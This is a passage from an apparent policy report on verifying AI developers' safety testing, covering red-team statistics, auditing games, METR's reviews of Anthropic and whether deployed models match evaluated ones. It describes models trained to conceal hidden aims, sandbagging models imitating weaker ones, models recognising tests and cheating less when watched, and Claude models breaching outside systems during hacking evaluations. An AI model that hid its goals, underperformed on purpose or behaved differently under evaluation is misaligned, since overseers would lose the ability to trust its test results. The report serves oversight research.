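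Anthropic came close to running this test by accident. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking evaluations, because an evaluation partner's supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which turned up the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

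The four known incidents can stand in for planted flaws. The second search found all four, but with so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 40 percent. The incidents also had a common cause, and the people who designed the search knew about all of them. The result is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic hasn't missed many more incidents of that sort, but not much evidence about other sorts. The episode also shows that outside review can help regardless of the reviewers' skill, since Anthropic found its own mistake because it had to hand over the material.

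### Comparing two teams

Nobody has to plant anything if two teams search the same system separately and then compare lists. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If team A finds *A* flaws, team B finds *B*, and *M* flaws appear on both lists, then

estimated total = *A* × *B* ÷ *M*

If team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, with 12 in common, team A has found 40 percent of the flaws on team B's list. If that list is a fair sample of all the flaws, team A has also found 40 percent of the total, which is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain. A standard approximation puts the total between about 65 and 130.

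Like the planted-flaw estimate, this one is unreliable when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 easy flaws and 150 that require a technique neither team knows. One team finds 40 of the easy flaws and the other finds 30, with 24 found by both, as would be expected by chance. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Having found 46 different flaws between them, the teams would wrongly conclude that they had found nearly all of them, when the true total is 200.

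Teams that think alike find many of the same flaws, and this large overlap also makes the estimate of undiscovered flaws too low. Two firms are not really independent if they hire from the same circle or use the same language model to generate attacks. Teams that divide up the work, with one taking biology and the other hacking, have little overlap, which makes the estimate too high. Underestimation seems more likely for red teams that share techniques, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

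The estimate also depends on what counts as one flaw. Endless different prompts can exploit a single weakness in a language model, so someone has to decide when two findings are the same. In the illustration, judging that 15 findings match instead of 12 would cut the estimate from 100 to 80. If the teams find no flaws in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. This is quite likely for a model with strong safeguards, where each team finds one or two flaws.

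### Fixing the plan in advance

None of these methods stops a developer from quietly dropping a bad result. A hash commitment can help here, by fixing what the developer planned and recorded before anyone knew how it would turn out. The procedure could go like this:

1. Before testing, the developer writes down the tests, the number of attempts, when testing will stop and what result would delay the release.
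2. It adds a long random string to the file, so that nobody can guess a short plan and check the guess. It then computes the hash and posts it in a dated public register.
3. As each test ends, it adds the result to a log. Every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can remove one without changing all the later hashes. The developer posts the latest hash every day.
4. After testing, an auditor gets the plan and the log, recomputes the hashes and checks that every planned test has a result.

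A developer can still cheat by running the tests privately first and then committing to the ones the model passes. It can also commit to five different plans and reveal only the most flattering, unless the register shows all five. Or it can log a false result, because a hash prevents later changes to an entry but does not verify it. Outsiders can reduce these risks by choosing some of the test questions after the developer has posted its plan, and by rerunning a random sample of the logged tests. If 20 of 200 entries are false and the auditor reruns 30, the chance that the sample includes at least one false entry is about 97 percent. Neither method would detect tests that the developer ran but never logged.

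Medicine offers some evidence that a register of planned studies exposes missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator with the published literature. In the journals, 94 percent of trials appeared positive, compared with 51 percent in the regulator's analysis.

Committing to a plan does little if the plan is vague, though. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. A company that committed to such a plan could read almost any result as a pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects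 more broadly that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. That seems right for loss of control, but it is less of an obstacle for narrower claims, such as that a model resisted 500 attacks of a specified kind. Developers could start committing to claims like that now.

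### Auditing games

Researchers have tried the planted-flaw method on models themselves, in exercises called auditing games. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes one at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to have a secret aim and gave four teams three days to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those quirks and to conceal its aim. The model also exploited other quirks that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list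 of habits.

The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the model's hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This fits Tlaie and Farrell's case for deeper access, but four teams are very few, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The training data also contained the invented documents used to instill the aim. Real auditors may not have this advantage, because a hidden aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

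Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the aim in 13 percent of runs, and that pooling many parallel runs raised this to 42 percent. Automated audits are easy to repeat, but at these success rates, a single run that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no such aim.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether auditors can detect models that deliberately underperform (sandbagging). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Querying the models failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising but were prone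 to false alarms. Training a model further on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an auditor couldn't treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging. This hardly matters to a developer that only wants to know what its model can do, and a red team that skips this kind of training has less excuse for missing a dangerous ability.

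Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their auditing agent found behaviours that the researchers had instilled through invented documents more easily than those they had instilled through examples of the behaviour. The 14-out-of-20 calculation has the same weakness that this result shows in real models, since the success rate depends partly on how the flaw was planted.

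These games measure how well people and their tools search under conditions someone else has set. A developer could put its own pre-release red team through one and publish the score. Anthropic already makes a related argument in its August risk report, citing its experience with adversarially designed training as one reason to doubt that its models have severe, undetected misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). It concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" based on that experience, and a stronger conclusion would be hard to defend given the results of the games.

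### What reviewers found inside

Most evidence about what developers keep private comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. These reviews mainly examine arguments about risk, which rely partly on red-teaming results. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal review and written answers, and let METR interview staff. In March 2026, METR reviewed a later report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was that models' ability to recognise tests may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of their behaviour.

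In a more ordinary case, a review that METR (2026) published in May found that Anthropic had given too little evidence for a conclusion that was apparently right. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

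In October, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

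Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can learn whether withheld material was favorable to the company. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving the examples out, but even a careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring. The review was also limited, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report and couldn't have found anything that the company had left out of the internal version.

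The November assessment went deeper, although it concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that from 12 August to 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and could question researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and was not given the chance. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

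Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although the public wording was not false, it gave the estimate without the company's doubt about it, and no outsider could have noticed the omission without seeing both versions.

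The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones.

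Readers can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

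### Rivals and paid assessors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions and got more wrong.

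A rival has the skill to test well and a commercial reason to look for faults. But it may also hold back, because the company it is testing is about to publish a report on the rival's own models. Both companies volunteered unflattering findings about themselves, which is modest evidence of their honesty. However, the models were already on sale, so the exercise couldn't affect the decision to release them. It also tested the models' behaviour without examining how hard either company had looked for problems beforehand.

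Developers more often hire specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Outside laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model, sometimes with safeguards removed or with access to the model's written reasoning. Subject experts try realistic tasks with the model and rate the help it gives. Reviewers assess OpenAI's methods when an experiment is too demanding for most outsiders to repeat.

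The third arrangement produced the clearest record of outside reviewers' influence. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and changed how OpenAI carried it out. OpenAI then published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. System cards rarely link findings to changes so directly.

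### Who pays and who controls publication

OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI.

In contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes outside assessors' own work product and the terms of the agreement, and assessors need written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about a publicly released version without that approval, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release it. If an assessor publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, lost interest or failed to get permission.

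METR's terms have varied from one engagement to the next:

| Engagement | What the reviewers could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessors, on terms described in 2025 | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Written approval before publication |
| METR's review of October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
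| METR's assessment of November 2026 | Internal measurements, scores for unreleased models, interviews | Redaction of non-public information; METR could disclose that it had happened |
| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over the risk analysis, but some redaction |

The right to disclose redactions is useful even when a reviewer reports none, because a reviewer who could have complained about cuts and didn't probably had little to complain about. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment learned that something important had been redacted, and can give its conclusions less weight.

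In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement and said it looks for evaluators that don't own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that METR's team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work.

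Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would cost millions of dollars to buy. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank with its regulator, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

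METR's record is a partial answer. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to report a miscounted survey answer, call its host's evidence far from adequate or suggest that the company had passed its own warning threshold, as METR has done. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in each of its May, October and November reviews. It has not yet publicly told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how the arrangement would work in that case. The objection about numbers is harder to answer, because six people have to choose what to look at and will depend on staff to tell them what exists. Developers' own auditors often can't make up for this, because seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit in their published policies.

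### Testing without permission

Researchers who don't want a contract can open an account and attack the model. They risk losing the account, because the terms of service usually forbid the behaviour that red-teaming requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this deters good-faith research and proposes two protections. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who follow rules on responsible disclosure. The second is a technical safe harbour, in which the company promises not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least gives them an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

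The number of researchers the bans deter is hard to estimate, because abandoned projects leave no trace and the evidence is largely individual cases and researchers' own accounts. Researchers do have reason to fear a ban, though. An academic who publishes under their own name and needs the same model for other work has more to lose than a criminal, who can open another account under a false name. Developers can reply that they often can't tell researchers from attackers by their prompts, and that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers beforehand, which would help with this problem but leave out researchers without an institution behind them.

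Progress since then has been piecemeal. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to waive some of their terms of service, but it protects researchers only when they test those companies' systems.

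## When is the deployed model the same as the one evaluated?

Red-teaming tells customers something about a product only if the product matches the system that the red team attacked. A developer that calls the two "the same model" could mean at least three things:

- The weights are identical, number for number.
- The answers come from the same distribution. For every input, the deployed system produces each possible answer with the same probability as the evaluated one. (Single answers needn't match, because language models choose their words partly at random.)
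- The performance is equal. The deployed system scores the same, within a stated margin, on the properties that the evaluation measured.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights but fail the other two standards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at writing programs that exploit software flaws. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its filters pass such requests to Opus 4.8. A hacking score for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor guide to what users can do with Fable 5.

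Two systems can also give the same answers with different weights. For example, an engineer can reorder the units within one layer of a neural network, along with their connections. This moves many of the numbers in the weight file, but the model computes the same thing, apart from rounding.

Equal performance is the weakest standard. Two systems may each refuse 99 out of 100 harmful requests, but one complies with a request for an insult and the other with a request for a nerve agent. If two systems' answers have the same distribution for every input, however, their scores on any test of those answers can differ only by chance.

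Nobody should expect the probabilities to match exactly, so a claim about answers needs a tolerance. One common measure of the gap between two systems, for a given input *x*, is

distance(*x*) = ½ Σ |P(answer *y* from deployed system) − P(answer *y* from evaluated system)|

with the sum running over all possible answers *y*. This is the most by which the two systems can differ in their chance of giving any particular kind of answer. Suppose the distance is at most 0.01 for every input, and the evaluated system never gives a harmful answer. The deployed system could then give one up to 1 percent of the time, or 10,000 times in a million requests. That might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for weapons advice. Averaging over inputs weakens the guarantee further. A change that affects one request in a thousand moves the average distance by at most 0.001, even if it completely rewrites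 the answers to the most dangerous requests.

### What can change after the test

| What changes | Could it invalidate a safety result? |
|---|---|
| A later snapshot | Yes, any result. More training can add abilities or weaken refusals. |
| Numerical precision | Usually only slightly, but a fault can corrupt answers, and borderline refusals may flip. |
| Hidden instructions | Yes, for results about behaviour. They can also make an able model look weak. |
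| Filters | Yes, for resistance to misuse, if the developer loosens them. Tests of the unfiltered model still stand. |
| Routing to another model | Yes. The result may describe a model that the user isn't talking to. |
| Tools | Yes. A tool can add abilities, and web access lets strangers feed the model malicious instructions. |
| Limits on reasoning | Yes. A higher limit can reveal new abilities, and a lower one can make the model more careless. |

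Whether a test result still holds after a change to the model depends on what the test showed. If testers found a model too weak to help build a weapon, later cutting its reasoning time leaves that finding intact, but adding a tool might overturn it. If they found that the model refuses dangerous requests, almost any change could undermine that finding, including one that makes the model less capable. OpenAI tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort and safety at the lowest setting. This helps, but it covers only one row of the table.

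Even the results within one system card can come from different snapshots of a model. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming in biology on an earlier version of Mythos 5 that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wrote that it hadn't directly compared this version with the final one, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That's reasonable, and the final model did take some of the automated biology tests. But Anthropic also wrote that its decision to place Mythos 5 below its second weapons threshold was much less clear than for earlier models, so a small difference between snapshots could change the result.

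A developer may also update a model after publishing the card. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its handling of people in distress, and published the safety results on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). By OpenAI's account, the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent, so users probably benefited. Still, for 24 days outsiders had no published safety results for the model people were using. A year later, OpenAI published a separate card for an update of two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks, malicious instructions and obeying restrictions.

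Hidden instructions matter most when a developer uses them to compensate for a weakness in the weights. Anthropic largely fixed Mythos 5's decline in handling self-harm by changing the standing instructions in claude.ai, its own chat service. Companies that build products on the API write their own instructions, so their customers may get the same weights without the fix.

### Four mismatches and how they came to light

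LMArena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, that it had entered was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

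LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder, the customised version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the version Meta had released to the public. It came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had hinted at the difference in its wording, and LMArena could measure it because Meta had released the weights. Outsiders couldn't have done the same with a closed model. The leaderboard measures popularity, but a company could likewise enter an unusually cautious version in a safety test.

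The second case was an accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, on 29 August, made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went astray.
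- On 25 August, engineers misconfigured some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code.
- New code for choosing each word, also from late August, triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system could then discard the likeliest next word.

The word-choosing fault shows how numerical precision can affect a model's output. Claude's calculations used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of them to 32-bit to save time. Different parts of the system then got different results for which word was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped that word. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. Engineers later removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail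 on the next.

Users exposed these faults by complaining. Reports began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. A small test could also have missed the routing fault. When the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, a test of 100 requests had a 45 percent chance of never reaching a wrong server. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, announced the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

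Anthropic said in the postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It also said it aims to give users the same quality on all three families of chips it uses, which is a weaker standard than giving identical answers.

Later that September, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a different model from the one they had chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the user lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September and says that technical data from the service revealed the switch. The replacement models included "gpt-5-chat-safety", a variant OpenAI hadn't documented. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could move individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5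 or a reasoning model.

OpenAI had announced a similar measure for people in acute distress earlier that month, so the general idea wasn't secret. But as The Decoder noted, users couldn't easily tell that a switch had happened unless they asked. OpenAI meant the router to make these conversations safer, and it may have. To check, an evaluator would have to test the router as well as the models, since a safe replacement model doesn't help if the router fails to send it the messages that need it.

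Anthropic planned the fourth mismatch and disclosed it in a system card, but did not notify the users it affected. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, stated that Anthropic was limiting Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* preserves the original passage, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable's restrictions on biology and hacking, by contrast, came with a visible notice (Fortune, 2026).

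*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, quotes the card's three examples of how Anthropic might do this. "Prompt modification" changes the instructions the model receives. "Steering vectors" push its internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs. "Parameter-efficient fine-tuning" usually adds a small set of trained numbers to the original weights. An outsider could therefore confirm that Anthropic had loaded the original weights file and still miss all three.

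Safety testers measuring how well the public Fable 5 could do AI research might also have mistaken the hidden limit for a lack of ability.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its apology and explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust would have taken longer. It could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release Fable sooner. Anthropic called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

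Anthropic confirms the reversal in its own card, in a changelog entry for 11 June. The safeguard now passes requests to an Opus model. In Anthropic's apps, users see which model has answered. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the customer has opted for automatic fallback. Willison's copy of the original wording is useful because Anthropic doesn't mention in the changelog that users couldn't see the first version of the safeguard.

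The Fable restriction also shows how little a narrow promise can cover. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic ruled out lowering model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nine months later it deliberately lowered quality based on the subject of the request, without breaking that promise. Forethought warns that a company could use the same techniques on a particular political party or a single person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to notice.

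### When the model recognises the test

A safety result may not apply to the deployed system even when that system meets all three standards. The same weights respond differently to different inputs, and test inputs differ from those in real use. If something in the input reveals that it is a test, a model may behave more carefully than it would otherwise. Rerunning the test on the deployed system won't reveal the problem, because the model can detect the test again.

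In 2015 US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold the same cars and software that the regulators had tested, and researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen designed its software to do this, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

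Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on AISI's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also described increased signs that the model knew when it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

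A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so better evidence comes from changing what it believes and observing what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent, even though the model's weights were the same in both conditions. Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The work was done in a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The comparison also covers only one, rather obvious trap.

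In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

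The two studies may agree more than they seem to. Peralice added a line mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour, which also hinted at the test's purpose. If the results depend on the model's guess about that purpose, a test score could make the model look better or worse than it is, and an outsider who knew only that the model had recognised the test couldn't tell which.

Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning can't rule out test awareness. Anthropic also found that the model was less aware of grading in deployment settings.

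### What a precise identity claim would name

For outsiders to be able to refute an identity claim, the developer would have to specify:

- the snapshot, identified by a hash commitment to the weights;
- the numerical precision and the software and chips that run the model;
- the standing instructions, tools and reasoning limits in each product;
- the filters, what happens when one triggers, and what the user sees;
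- every model to which the system can route a request, and the rules for choosing;
- the customers, regions and dates that the claim covers;
- the standard of sameness, with a test and a margin if the claim is about answers or performance.

Meta couldn't have presented its leaderboard score as Maverick's under such a claim, because the tested and released snapshots differed. Anthropic would have had to list the hidden limit on Fable 5 among the filters. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic could have made a precise claim without knowing it was false. That claim would still have been useful, because customers could have pointed to the exact promise Anthropic was breaking.

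Outsiders can use statistical tests on a deployed model's answers to check parts of the claim that it is the model the developer evaluated. Attestation and other technical proofs can check parts of the claim from inside the developer's systems. Neither approach would establish that the model behaves in use as it did in tests. Showing that requires evidence from real use, such as the comparison OpenAI says it is starting to track.

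Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system should behave. Several developers already publish a model spec, which sets out how they want their model to behave. A company could instead declare that its existing spec applies equally to the model and to everything around it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude serves as a model spec, and it calls on Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought argues that the original Fable safeguard plausibly broke this commitment, even though Anthropic hadn't changed what it trained the model to do.

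Forethought also wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed measures that alter answers under particular conditions. Companies would have to disclose any measures of this kind prominently, not deep in a system card. An employee who found a secret measure could then cite a clear promise when blowing the whistle. Forethought concedes that such pledges offer rather weak protection, and says outside verification should follow.

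The practical objection is that deployed systems can change daily. In the last week of August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured one set of servers, rewrote the code that chooses words and rebalanced its traffic. A company can't repeat weeks of red-teaming after every change, and a document listing every setting would soon be out of date and might help attackers find gaps in the filters.

A system spec could avoid much of this by stating rules and limits instead of settings. For example, a company could promise never to switch models without telling the user, but still let engineers move traffic between identical servers. It could keep the detailed settings in a private, dated log for auditors, and rerun a small set of safety tests after each change. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and it could include safety tests in them.

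The harder problem is deciding which changes are important enough to trigger a retest. The traffic change of 29 August looked routine, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect it with that day's spike in complaints. A rule requiring retests only after changes that engineers considered significant would not have triggered one. Continuous tests on the live system wouldn't depend on that judgment, but they would need enough requests, spread across enough servers and products, to catch a fault that affects fewer than one request in a hundred.

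## Can users detect a different model by querying it?

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can send questions and study the answers. (The provider is the company that runs the API, either the developer or a business that hosts or resells the developer's model.) One answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because a model's answers vary randomly and different models often give the same answer. A tester needs many answers and a rule for deciding when they look too unusual to have come from the claimed model.

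### The hypothesis test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Write P(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the claimed model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and Q(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the API gives that answer. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the provider is honest:

H₀: Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the tester's range

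H₁: Q(*y* | *x*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*) for some of those prompts

The tester flags the API if its answers would be very unlikely under H₀. Two probabilities describe how good such a test is:

false-alarm rate = P(the test flags the API, if H₀ is true)

power = P(the test flags the API, if H₁ is true)

Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate at about 5 percent and then try to maximize power. At that rate, a test with 5 percent power is worthless, because flagging 5 percent of APIs at random would do just as well. Power also depends on the substitution, so a test that nearly always catches a swap to another company's model may almost never catch a slightly altered copy of the right one.

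H₀ is about answers, not weights, so a hidden instruction would violate it even with the original weights in place.

A pass is usually weaker evidence than a flag. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and power of 50 percent, a flag multiplies the odds of substitution by 10 (0.5/0.05), while a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.9 (0.95/0.5).

### Names, styles and scores

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four open models, and compressed versions of them, questions of this kind 500 times each. (Compression, or quantisation, stores the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run.) At best, the answers identified the model's family and developer. The models answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Standing instructions can also change the name a model gives, so a correct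 name is weak evidence of its identity, although a wrong one may expose a careless provider.

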